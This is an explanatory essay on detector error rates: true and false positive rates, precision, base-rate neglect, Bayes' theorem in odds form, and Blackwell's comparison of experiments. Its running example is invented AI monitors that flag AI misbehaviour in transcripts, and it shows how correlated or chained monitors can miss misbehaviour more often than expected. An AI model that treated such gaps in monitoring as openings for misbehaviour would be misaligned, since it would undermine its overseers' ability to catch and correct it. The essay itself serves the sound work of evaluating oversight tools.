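# Stating a detector's error rates given the true state

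## What does "90% accurate" mean?

A detector is any procedure that examines a case and either raises an alarm or does not. Blood tests for diabetes, spam filters, baggage scanners and radiologists reading chest films are all detectors. The true state of a case is whether the thing being looked for, such as the disease or the bomb, is present. The detector's output is evidence about the true state, but it is sometimes misleading. AI developers now use detectors called monitors on their own systems. These are classifiers or second models that read an AI system's outputs, reasoning or internal activations and flag misbehaviour.

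Calling a detector "90% accurate" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the detector alarms in 90% of the cases where the thing it looks for is present, written P(alarm | present) = 0.90, where the bar stands for "given". It may mean that 90% of its alarms are correct, written P(present | alarm) = 0.90. Or it may mean that 90% of all its verdicts, counting both alarms and silences, match the true state.

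The three can differ widely. Remein and Wilkerson tried the Folin-Wu test, a colour test for sugar in the blood, on 70 diabetic patients and 510 presumably healthy people. *Biostatistics*, a tutorial on tables of this kind, reproduces their counts, in which 56 of the diabetics and 49 of the healthy people tested positive. The test caught 80% of the diabetics, 53% of its 105 positive results were right, and 89% of all 580 results were right. A manufacturer could also truthfully print "90%" on the box, meaning the share of healthy people who tested negative (461 of 510).

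### The two-by-two table

Putting the counts in a table of true state against output clears up most of the confusion. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 transcripts of an AI system at work, and 1,000 of them contain misbehaviour. The base rate, which is the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the monitor raises an alarm on 90% of the transcripts with misbehaviour and on 1% of those without. These figures are invented, but they are enough to fill in every cell of the table.

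| True state | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour present | 900 caught | 100 missed | 1,000 |
| Misbehaviour absent | 9,990 false alarms | 989,010 correctly passed | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Each rate is one cell divided by a total, and the usual mistake is using the wrong total. Dividing by the row total keeps the true state fixed. In the upper row, 900 out of 1,000 gives a true positive rate of 0.90, and the other 100 give a miss rate of 0.10. In the lower row, 9,990 out of 999,000 gives a false positive rate of 0.01.

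Dividing down a column keeps the output fixed instead. The monitor raised 10,890 alarms and 900 of them were right, so its precision, P(present | alarm), is about 8.3%. Roughly eleven alarms in twelve are false. Its silences deserve far more trust, since only about one passed transcript in 9,900 hides misbehaviour. (Bayes' theorem yields the same precision without a table, for any base rate.)

Several professions have their own names for these fractions. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* matches terms from perception experiments with those from medicine and hypothesis testing. In hypothesis testing, "absent" corresponds to the null hypothesis and an alarm corresponds to rejecting it. The CBU statistics Wiki's *SignalDetectionTheory* page adds the statisticians' terms "power" and "size".

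| Rate | In the example | Medicine | Signal detection | Statistics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 | sensitivity | hit rate | power | recall |
| Miss rate | 100 / 1,000 = 0.10 | 1 − sensitivity | miss rate | Type II error rate (β) | false negative rate |
| False positive rate | 9,990 / 999,000 = 0.01 | 1 − specificity | false-alarm rate | Type I error rate (α), size | false positive rate |
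| True negative rate | 989,010 / 999,000 = 0.99 | specificity | correct-rejection rate | 1 − α | true negative rate |
| Precision | 900 / 10,890 = 0.083 | positive predictive value | – | 1 − false discovery rate | precision |

Specialists make mistakes here too. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Label-Free 3-D Optical Coherence Microscopy Images*, a paper on scans of cervical tissue, defines specificity in words as the percentage of actual negatives that the method identifies as negative. But the formula below the definition divides true positives by all positive results, which gives precision. This may just be a misprint.

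The Metropolitan Police and University of Essex researchers disagreed about the error rate of face recognition trials in London because they divided the same mistakes by different totals. In the trials, cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist. Only 8 of 42 matches across six trials were correct, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The other 34 matches were wrong, which gives the 81% error rate from the Essex study that Davies (2019) reported in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*. The police put the error rate at 0.1%. The researchers had divided the mistakes by the number of matches and the police by the number of faces scanned, as the privacy advocate Paul Bischoff explained to Verdict.

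Bischoff called the police figure "hugely inflated and deceptive", which is only partly fair. Hardly anyone who walks past a camera is on a watchlist, so wrong matches divided by all faces is very close to the false positive rate, which is the figure an ordinary pedestrian would want for the risk of being wrongly matched. An officer about to stop somebody needs the 81%. The police were wrong to offer their number as a measure of accuracy, because a camera that never matched anyone would have an error rate of zero by that measure. Neither figure shows how many wanted people walked past unmatched.

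The argument has continued in much the same terms. In figures up to May 2023, the campaign group Big Brother Watch counts 2,825 false matches among 3,140 flags in South Wales, or about 90% of flags. It complains that the London force prefers to quote false matches as a share of faces seen, which is 0.017%.

### Where the names come from

Textbooks commonly credit the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" to the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) compared four kinds of chest film for tuberculosis screening. It defined sensitivity as the probability of diagnosing a positive case correctly, and specificity as the same probability for a negative case. But Yerushalmy introduced the pair as "the usual procedure", which suggests he did not coin the terms, and *On the Origin of Sensitivity and Specificity* (Binney, 2021)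 traces both ideas to the syphilis tests of the early 1900s.

The terms were not yet settled when Yerushalmy wrote. In the same year, Berkson (1947) argued in *Cost-Utility as a Measure of the Efficiency of a Test* that a test needs two numbers rather than a single index. But in that paper's abstract, "specificity" rises with the yield of false positives, the reverse of its current meaning.

The terms "hit" and "false alarm" come from radar, where an operator had to tell a faint echo from noise. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) formulated this problem mathematically in *The theory of signal detectability*. An observer receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the early work took place at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, where Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green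 turned the mathematics into a theory of how people detect sounds and other stimuli. Swets also played a large part in bringing the theory to medical diagnosis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. The "receiver" in the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve refers to the radar receiver. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold changes.

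### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy adds the two correct cells of the table and divides by the total number of transcripts. For the monitor above, that gives (900 + 989,010) / 1,000,000, or 98.99%. A monitor that never alarms would be wrong about the 1,000 transcripts with misbehaviour and right about the other 999,000, for an accuracy of 99.9%. Its accuracy would be almost a percentage point higher even though it catches no misbehaviour.

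In 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools three months of his results, in which 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. Within two months of Finley's paper, the critic G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

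Yet Finley's forecasts did contain information. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he missed 23 other tornadoes. His true positive rate was therefore 28/51, or 55%, and his false positive rate was 72/2,752, or 2.6%. In November 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate, which gives Finley a score of 0.523.

Peirce derived the index by imagining that a share *i* of the forecasts came from an infallible forecaster and the rest from someone guessing. If the guesser calls a tornado with probability *r*, whatever the weather, the true positive rate is *i* + (1 − *i*)*r* and the false positive rate is (1 − *i*)*r*. Subtracting the second from the first gives *i*, which is the index. A forecaster who always or never calls a tornado scores 0. The monitor in the running example scores 0.89 even though most of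 its alarms are false, so Peirce's index can't replace precision.

Finley's table is now a classroom exercise, and people still misread it. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather-research body, correctly gives 72% as the share of his tornado forecasts that were false alarms. (Forecasters call this the false alarm *ratio*, which is easily confused with the false-alarm *rate* of 2.6%.) But the page later gives the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm as roughly 45 to 1, when they were actually 28 to 72. Forty-five is the odds *ratio*, which is the odds of a tornado after a tornado forecast divided by the odds after a forecast of no tornado.

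Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers*, a review of methods for predicting outcomes such as a patient's response to treatment, criticizes the overall error rate for this reason. A patient who is wrongly denied a therapy that would have worked may die, while a patient who is given a therapy that doesn't work suffers side effects without any benefit.

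Even with equal stakes there would be a difficulty, which the formula for accuracy brings out:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

Accuracy is the average of the success rates on cases where the thing is present and cases where it is absent, weighted by how common each is in the population. At a base rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate gets a weight of one in a thousand, so a monitor that kept its 1% false positive rate but caught no misbehaviour would still be 98.9% accurate. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad transcripts, the original monitor would score 94.5% and the one that catches nothing would score 49.5%.

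The philosopher David Sherry (2005), in *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, illustrates this with a puzzle by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a witness reports the colour of a cab after an accident in a city where 15% of cabs are blue and 85% are green. Sherry imagines a witness who is right about 50% of blue cabs and 85% of green ones. If the court tests him on cabs in the city's proportions, his accuracy is 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.85, or about 80%. If it tests him on equal numbers of each colour, his accuracy is 67.5%.

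His eyesight is the same in both tests. Sherry concludes that "identifying cab colour correctly" is a pseudo-propensity, a by-product of two genuine ones, namely the tendency to say "blue" when he sees a blue cab and the tendency to say "green" when he sees a green one. A different mix of cabs should not change those tendencies, though worse lighting could.

The Folin-Wu figures have the same weakness. The investigators chose how many diabetics and how many healthy people to test, which is why *Biostatistics* allows percentages only within each group. If they had tested 510 of each and found the same rates, overall accuracy would have fallen from 89% to 85%, and the share of positive results that were correct would have risen from 53% to 89%.

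If a witness is right about 80% of blue cabs and 80% of green ones, he is right about 80% of any mixture, so a single figure describes his accuracy. But that figure alone cannot show that the two rates are equal. Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 wording left this open, saying that the witness saw a sample of cabs, half of them blue, and identified 80% correctly. As Sherry observes, that would also fit a witness who is right about 60% of blue cabs and every green one. Such a witness would be 94% accurate on the city's cabs. In the 1982 version, he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time, which gives both rates.

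## How much should an alarm change a belief?

An alarm from the monitor in the running example raises the probability that a transcript contains misbehaviour from 0.1% to 8.3%. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability for any other base rate, and the arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999, and odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 3/4.

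There are two ways to work out the probability that a transcript both contains misbehaviour and sets off the monitor. One is to multiply the base rate by the true positive rate, which gives P(present) × P(alarm | present). The other is to multiply the share of all transcripts that set off an alarm by the precision, which gives P(alarm) × P(present | alarm). Both products are the same number, so

P(present | alarm) = P(present) × P(alarm | present) / P(alarm)

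The same reasoning for transcripts without misbehaviour gives

P(absent | alarm) = P(absent) × P(alarm | absent) / P(alarm)

Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of P(alarm):

P(present | alarm) / P(absent | alarm) = [P(present) / P(absent)] × [P(alarm | present) / P(alarm | absent)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds after the alarm. It equals the prior odds (first bracket), which are the odds before the alarm, times the likelihood ratio (second bracket). The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the detector alarms when the thing is present as when it is absent.

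The monitor's likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. After an alarm, prior odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999, which is a probability of 90 / (90 + 999), or 8.3%, as in the table of counts.

Silence also has a likelihood ratio. The monitor stays silent on 10% of transcripts with misbehaviour and 99% of those without, so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.10. A silence therefore cuts the odds of misbehaviour to about a tenth of what they were. The next table applies both ratios to four base rates.

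| Base rate | Prior odds | Odds after an alarm | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 90 to 9 | 90.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 90 to 99 | 47.6% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 90 to 999 | 8.3% | 0.01% |

If a developer tests the monitor on equal numbers of good and bad transcripts, nearly 99% of its alarms will be right. On ordinary traffic, with the same error rates, eleven out of twelve alarms will be wrong. An alarm is equally likely to be right or wrong when one transcript in 91 is bad.

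At a base rate of 0.1%, catching more of the misbehaviour would barely improve the precision. A monitor that caught every case but kept its 1% false positive rate would have a likelihood ratio of 100 and a precision of 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 90% of cases would raise the likelihood ratio to 900 and the precision to 47.4%. The risk that a transcript that raises no alarm contains misbehaviour depends mainly on the miss rate. Halving the miss rate halves that risk, while halving the false positive rate hardly changes it.

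For mental arithmetic, precision is roughly the base rate divided by the false positive rate. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) points out that this shortcut gives a close estimate when the condition is rare, the test catches nearly every case, and most alarms are false. For an HIV test with a base rate of 0.2%, a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 2%, the shortcut gives 10% and the full formula gives 9%. For the monitor, the shortcut gives 10% instead of 8.3%.

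An alarm can greatly increase a probability and still leave it low. *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016), a textbook chapter, describes a blood test that is positive in 99.5% of people with a disease and 0.5% of people without it. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, a positive result raises the chance of having it from 0.1% to 16.6%, which is 166 times the chance before the test.

All this assumes that the base rate is known, but there may be several to choose from. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning*, Gigerenzer recalls the HIV test that his green card application required. He believed that about 0.02% of German men had the virus, and that the test was positive for 99% of infected men and 0.5% of uninfected men. Of 10,000 German men, two would have the virus and test positive, and about 50 more would test positive without it, so a positive result would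 mean about a 4% chance of infection. But he also belonged to other groups with other base rates, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which group to use. In a group where the virus was ten times as common, the same result would mean about a 28% chance of infection.

### The cab problem

The cab puzzle from the previous section works the same way. In the version from *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), a city has two cab companies, Green with 85% of the cabs and Blue with 15%. One of these cabs has an accident at night and drives off. A witness says the cab was blue, and the court finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time under the conditions of that night. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

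The prior odds of blue are 15 to 85. The witness says "blue" for 80% of blue cabs and 20% of green ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The posterior odds are

(15/85) × (0.80/0.20) = 12/17

and the probability is 12 / (12 + 17), or 0.41. In counts, if the witness saw 100 of the city's cabs, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, and he would also call 17 of the 85 green ones blue.

The witness's testimony raises the probability that the cab was blue from 15% to 41%, so the cab is still more likely to have been green. For the probability to reach 50%, the witness would have to identify 85% of the cabs of each colour correctly, which matches the share of green cabs. The 41% figure assumes that blue and green cabs are equally prone to accidents, that the 80% is a rate for each true colour (some philosophers dispute this), and that the rate held on the night of the accident, which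 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum questioned.

It also assumes that the court knows the witness's accuracy exactly. In *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty*, Dewitt, Fenton and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens if the police have tested the witness only five times and he was right four times. In their version, one candidate cab in ten is blue. When the witness says "blue", the probability that the cab was blue rises from 10% to 30.7%. The best estimate of his accuracy falls from 80% to 71.9%, because he has reported something unlikely and may well be wrong.

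Likewise, when any detector has a short test record, an alarm about something rare is evidence that the thing is there, and also weak evidence that the detector makes more mistakes than its test indicated. After thousands of test cases, the second effect would be negligible. Few people reason this way unprompted. Of the 131 people in the experiment, about half left their estimate of the witness's accuracy unchanged. About a quarter raised it, which was circular because they had assumed he was right about the cab.

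### Combining two detectors

Suppose the developer adds a second monitor with the same error rates as the first, and both raise an alarm on the same transcript. If their errors are independent given the true state, the likelihood ratios multiply. Independence here means that the second monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour and alarms on 1% of harmless transcripts, whether or not the first monitor raised an alarm. The alarms will still tend to occur together, since misbehaviour sets off both monitors.

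Two alarms then have a likelihood ratio of 90 × 90, or 8,100. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds of misbehaviour become 8,100 to 999, a probability of 89.0%. Of the million transcripts, both monitors alarm on 810 with misbehaviour and about 100 without.

Now suppose that both monitors tend to raise false alarms on the same transcripts, perhaps because both react to the deletion of files, even when the user asked for it. The second monitor's false positive rate over all harmless transcripts is still 1%, but it alarms on half of the 9,990 harmless transcripts that set off the first. Both now alarm on 4,995 harmless transcripts instead of about 100. If both still alarm on 810 real cases, the precision of a double alarm is 810 / 5,805, or 14.0%. The second alarm multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.50, or 1.8, instead of the 90 the developer expected.

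A developer can't detect this by testing the monitors separately. Each has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01 in both scenarios, so separate tests can't distinguish a precision of 89% from one of 14%, however many transcripts they include. To find out, the developer has to run both monitors on the same transcripts and count how often they alarm together within each true state. In the extreme case, where the second monitor is a copy of the first, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the precision stays at 8.3%.

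Misses can overlap as well. If the errors were independent, only 10 of the 1,000 transcripts with misbehaviour would get past both monitors. If the second monitor misses half of the 100 that the first one misses, 50 get past both.

A developer may also put the detectors in series, so that a cheap one reads everything and an expensive one reads only what the first has flagged. The probability that both alarm on a case of misbehaviour is then

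P(first alarms | present) × P(second alarms | present and first alarmed)

and the same holds with "absent" in place of "present". So the likelihood ratio of the second alarm is

P(second alarms | present and first alarmed) / P(second alarms | absent and first alarmed)

These rates may differ greatly from the ones measured when the second detector was tested on ordinary transcripts. The harmless transcripts that reach it resembled misbehaviour enough to set off the first detector, so they are probably harder than average to classify. If it wrongly flags half of them, its 1% false positive rate on ordinary transcripts is still correct but useless here. The cases of misbehaviour that reach it may be easier than average, because the first detector missed the subtle ones. The sensible way to measure these rates is to run the second detector on a sample of the first one's alarms.

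Gigerenzer's HIV test was a series of this kind, because the immigration office refused a green card only after a second test had confirmed the first. On his figures, about two of every 52 men who test positive once are infected. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would clear nearly all of the 50 uninfected men, and about 89% of the men who tested positive twice would be infected. But if something lasting in a man's blood caused the first false alarm, repeating the same test would probably produce another, and the second positive would add little evidence of infection.

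### Reports with many possible answers

The monitors and the cab witness choose between two answers. Many other reports pick one possibility from thousands, which makes it easy to put the wrong error rate into the formula. This point comes from an argument about miracles. David Hume argued in 1748 that no testimony establishes a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous. Richard Price, the minister who got Bayes's essay published after Bayes's death, replied in 1767 that people routinely, and rightly, accept testimony to very improbable events. When a newspaper that is usually right prints the winning number in a lottery, its readers believe it, although the odds against that number were enormous.

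Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets and a newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time. One morning it prints 4,271. The prior odds that this ticket won are 1 to 9,999. If the false positive rate were 1%, the likelihood ratio would be 99, and the probability that 4,271 had won would be just under 1%. That can't be right, since the same calculation would apply to any number the newspaper printed, and 99% of the numbers it prints are correct.

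The mistake is in the false positive rate. The newspaper prints *some* wrong number 1% of the time, but the formula needs the probability that it prints 4,271 in particular when another ticket has won. An error could have produced any of 9,999 wrong numbers. If they are all equally likely, the probability of this one is 0.01 / 9,999, or about one in a million. The posterior odds are then

(1 / 9,999) × 0.99 / (0.01 / 9,999) = 99

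or 99 to 1. The number of tickets cancels out, so the newspaper is as credible about a lottery with a million tickets as about one with ten.

The result would be different if the errors favoured one number. Suppose that every error comes from an employee who holds ticket 4,271 and sometimes prints that number instead of the winning one. The paper is still right 99% of the time, but the probability that it prints 4,271 when another ticket has won is now the full 1%. A reader who sees 4,271 in the paper should give that ticket a chance of just under 1% of having won, and can trust any other number completely. A telephone service that answered only "won" or "lost", and was right 99% of the time in either case, would be no better than this paper, because the only possible error about a losing ticket is a false "won".

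Price's example refutes the idea that a report loses credibility simply because the event is improbable, but it offers more limited support for miracles. People who invent or misremember a marvel don't choose at random from everything that might have happened, because some stories are much more attractive to tell than others. The probability of hearing that particular story when nothing happened may therefore be well above one in a million, and a defender of the miracle has to estimate that probability.

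The cab witness's report would also be stronger evidence if he had more colours to choose from. Suppose he could name any of 20 colours, and his errors, still 20% of the time, were spread evenly over the 19 wrong ones. He would then call a green cab blue only about 1% of the time. In the same city, with 85% green cabs and 15% blue, his report of a blue cab would make blue 93% probable, even though he is still right 80% of the time. Similarly, the developer of a monitor that sorts transcripts by type of misbehaviour needs a table of the probability of each label given each true state, not just an overall error rate.

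### How people answer these questions

Tversky and Kahneman report that when they gave a large number of people slightly different versions of the cab problem, 80% was both the median and the most common answer. That is the probability that the witness says "blue" if the cab is blue, but people were asked for the probability that the cab is blue if the witness says "blue".

Without the witness, almost everyone used the base rate and answered 15%. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group how likely the witness was to say "blue", before revealing what he had said. The usual answer was again 15%. The correct answer is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 29%. The people who answered 15% had left out the false alarms, in which the witness calls a green cab blue.

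Doctors make the same mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman describe a 1978 study in which Casscells and two colleagues questioned 60 people at Harvard Medical School: 20 house officers, 20 fourth-year students and 20 attending physicians. They described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%, then asked for the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. Almost half answered 95%, which is the true negative rate. The average answer was 56%, and only 11 people gave the correct answer of 2%. The researchers didn't give the true positive rate, so the 2% assumes that the test catches every case. If it missed some, the correct answer would be lower.

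The best-known medical example is mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer. One per cent of the women screened at age forty have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 8.3, which raises the probability of cancer from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 7.8%. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated this probability at between 70% and 80%. Those estimates are close to the true positive rate and about ten times too high.

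Psychologists have argued over whether people ignore base rates altogether. Whether people use a base rate seems to depend on what it is about. Tversky and Kahneman changed the cab problem so that the companies were the same size but Green cabs had 85% of the accidents. The correct answer was still 41%, but the median answer fell from 80% to 60%, presumably because an accident record, unlike fleet size, suggests reckless drivers. Bar-Hillel's *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980) argues more generally that people combine the base rate with the other evidence when the two seem equally relevant to the case. In one of Bar-Hillel's variants, the witness was replaced by a report that the cab had an intercom, which 80% of green cabs and 20% of blue ones have. The median answer was 48%, so these respondents had not ignored the base rate.

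The design of the experiment matters too. *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* presents data from an online version in which each person judged many combinations of base rate and testimony. The share of night-time accidents involving Blue cabs was 15%, 30%, 70% or 85%, and the witness correctly identified 60% or 80% of the cabs of each colour. People who saw the base rate change from one question to the next adjusted their answers, but not by enough.

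| Blue cabs' share of accidents | The 80% witness's report | Bayes' theorem | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | "blue" | 96% | 78% |
| 85% | "green" | 58% | 48% |
| 15% | "blue" | 41% | 53% |
| 15% | "green" | 4% | 32% |

The two middle rows show the error most clearly. The base rate should outweigh the witness's contrary report there, but on average people sided slightly with the witness. In the other two rows the witness and the base rate agree, and people's answers were too cautious. These results are good but limited evidence against total neglect of base rates. The base rates were shares of accidents, which people had also been readier to use in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, and seeing four different values probably drew attention to them.

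Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that the trouble came from how researchers presented the numbers. They imagined a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a certain disease. Eight of the 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. The chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease is 8 / (8 + 95). The doctor needs only those two counts because they already reflect the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies.

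The counts must come from a sample that keeps the population's proportions, and the Folin-Wu sample did not keep them. Percentages don't qualify either, even in a phrase such as "1% of women", because the reader still has to multiply each error rate by a base rate.

To test the idea, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote problems such as the mammography question in four versions, two with probabilities and two with counts. In each pair, one version gave the base rate and both error rates, and the other gave only the two numbers needed for the final division. In the shorter version with counts, for example, 103 of every 1,000 women test positive, and 8 of every 1,000 both test positive and have cancer. Participants wrote down their reasoning. An answer counted as Bayesian only if it was exactly right, apart from rounding to a whole percentage point, and the written reasoning showed a valid method.

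Across several thousand solutions, up to 50% of answers from people with no training in statistics were Bayesian when the problems used counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that counts also improved physicians' answers in each of four diagnostic tasks, and that 46% of the physicians' answers were Bayesian when they were given counts.

Later research has confirmed the improvement but found it smaller. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, used a meta-analysis to reconcile twenty years of such experiments. They found that 24% of people solve the problems when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, start from this result and ask why about three in four people still fail with natural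 frequencies.

Researchers also disagree about why the counts help. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer contrast two explanations. The first is that people evolved to process natural frequencies easily and automatically. The second is that counts help people see that one group is part of another, as women who have cancer and test positive are part of the group who test positive, but people still have to reason their way to the answer.

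In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*) found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. This result fits the second explanation better, because an ability that evolution had given to everyone should have shown up more widely.

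## Why state error rates given the true state?

A monitor's four counts, as shares of all transcripts, add up to 100%, so three well-chosen numbers determine all four. One such set is the base rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Another is the alarm rate (the share of all transcripts that set off an alarm), the precision, and the negative predictive value (the medical term for the share of non-alarms that are correct).

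Anyone who has one set can work out the other. If the base rate is *b*, the true positive rate *t* and the false positive rate *f*, then

alarm rate = *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*

precision = *bt* / alarm rate

correct silences = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) / (1 − alarm rate)

To get back to the base rate, add the misbehaviour that the monitor caught to the misbehaviour that it missed:

base rate = alarm rate × precision + (1 − alarm rate) × (1 − correct silences)

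For any one population, then, the two sets carry the same information, so a developer who only ever ran the monitor on the same traffic could publish either. The argument for conditioning on the true state applies when somebody uses the monitor on a different population.

Suppose a second company uses the monitor from the running example on traffic where one transcript in 100 contains misbehaviour, instead of one in 1,000. The transcripts are otherwise of the same kind.

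| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Alarm rate | 1.09% | 1.89% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 47.6% |
| Correct silences | 99.99% | 99.90% |

The second company can keep the developer's two error rates and replace only the base rate. If the developer had published the last three rows instead, all three figures would be wrong for the new traffic.

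The error rates stay put because the monitor reads one transcript at a time, and its output depends on what is in that transcript. More misbehaviour elsewhere doesn't change how it reacts to this one. (The rates can still change for other reasons, for instance if the new misbehaviour is subtler, and the biostatistician Frank Harrell objects to using them at all.)

Another reason is that a detector can have any pair of error rates at any base rate, but the base rate limits which combinations of precision and correct silences are possible. The base rate is a weighted average of the probability of misbehaviour after an alarm and the probability after a silence, so it must lie between them. For the monitor on its original traffic, these probabilities are 8.3% after an alarm and 0.01% after a silence. If one transcript in ten contained misbehaviour, no monitor could have both of these figures.

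### Precision can rank detectors wrongly

A bad detector can have much higher precision than a good one if their precisions are measured on different populations. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and a degraded copy reverses each verdict with a probability of 10%. The copy alarms on 82% of the cases where the thing is present (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) and 18% of the cases where it is absent (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10).

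| Base rate | Precision of the original | Precision of the degraded copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 69.2% | 53.2% |

If one laboratory tests a detector where the base rate is 1%, and another tests a copy with added noise where the base rate is 20%, they will report precisions of 8% and 53%. A buyer who compared those figures would choose the noisier copy. The original has true and false positive rates of 0.90 and 0.10, while the copy has rates of 0.82 and 0.18. A buyer who compared these rates would choose the original, whatever the base rate at each laboratory.

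A detector can also get worse while its precision stays the same, even within a single population. Suppose the original detector starts to lose half of its alarms at random. It now misses 55% of cases instead of 10%, and raises false alarms on 5% of non-cases instead of 10%. At a base rate of 1%, its precision is 8.3% both before and after the fault.

### When is one detector better for every purpose?

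In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every use. He defined an "experiment" as a list of probability distributions over the possible outcomes, one for each state of the world. With two states and two outcomes, two numbers are enough to specify the list. For a detector, they are the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and the definition does not include the base rate.

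Someone who acts on a detector's output has one expected loss if the target is present and another if it is absent. Blackwell calls one experiment more informative than another if, for every set of actions and every way of assigning losses to their consequences, someone using the first can achieve every pair of expected losses achievable with the second.

A degraded copy can never be more useful than its original, because the owner of the original can imitate the copy by reversing 10% of the verdicts at random. The imitation has the same alarm rate as the copy in each state, so it has the same expected loss at any base rate. The owner can therefore do at least as well as someone with the copy, and can usually do better by leaving the verdicts alone.

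Blackwell also proved the converse for two states. If no random scrambling of detector A's outputs would reproduce detector B's error rates, then B is the better choice for some combination of base rate and harm from each kind of error. So A is at least as good as B for every purpose exactly when B is equivalent to A with its outputs randomly scrambled.

For detectors that only alarm or stay silent, Blackwell's test amounts to comparing likelihood ratios. Detector A is at least as informative as B if its alarm has at least as high a likelihood ratio as B's and its silence has at least as low a one. The original above has ratios of 9 for an alarm and 0.11 for silence, and the copy has 4.6 and 0.22.

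*Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* (Börgers, 2023) reduces comparing detectors for every purpose to comparing them on a single family of choices. For a monitor, the choice is whether to block a transcript or let it pass. Blocking has value 0 whether or not the transcript contains misbehaviour. Passing a harmless transcript gains κ, and passing one with misbehaviour loses 1 − κ, with κ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to pass a transcript whenever the probability of misbehaviour is at most κ. If one detector does at least as well as another for every κ, it does at least as well in every decision problem, including those with many possible actions.

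The base rate needs no separate check, because halving the odds of misbehaviour affects the choice in the same way as halving the harm from letting it pass. The original detector is never worse than the copy, though sometimes it is no better. Starting from even odds, the original is worth 0.20 per transcript at κ = 0.5 and the copy is worth 0.16. At κ = 0.15, the original is worth 0.025 and the copy is worth nothing. At κ = 0.05, both are worthless, because even a transcript the original doesn't flag has a 10% chance of misbehaviour, so a careful operator would block everything.

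Many pairs of detectors have no such order. Compare the monitor from the running example with a second monitor that catches 50% of misbehaviour and alarms on 0.1% of harmless transcripts. The second monitor's alarms are stronger evidence of misbehaviour, with a likelihood ratio of 500 against 90, but its lack of an alarm is much weaker evidence that a transcript is harmless. On a million transcripts at a base rate of 0.1%, the first monitor catches 400 more cases and raises 8,991 more false alarms, or about 22 for each extra catch. At a base rate of 1%, it raises only about two more false alarms for each extra catch. Which monitor to buy depends on the traffic and on how bad a miss is, and a buyer needs the error rates to work that out.

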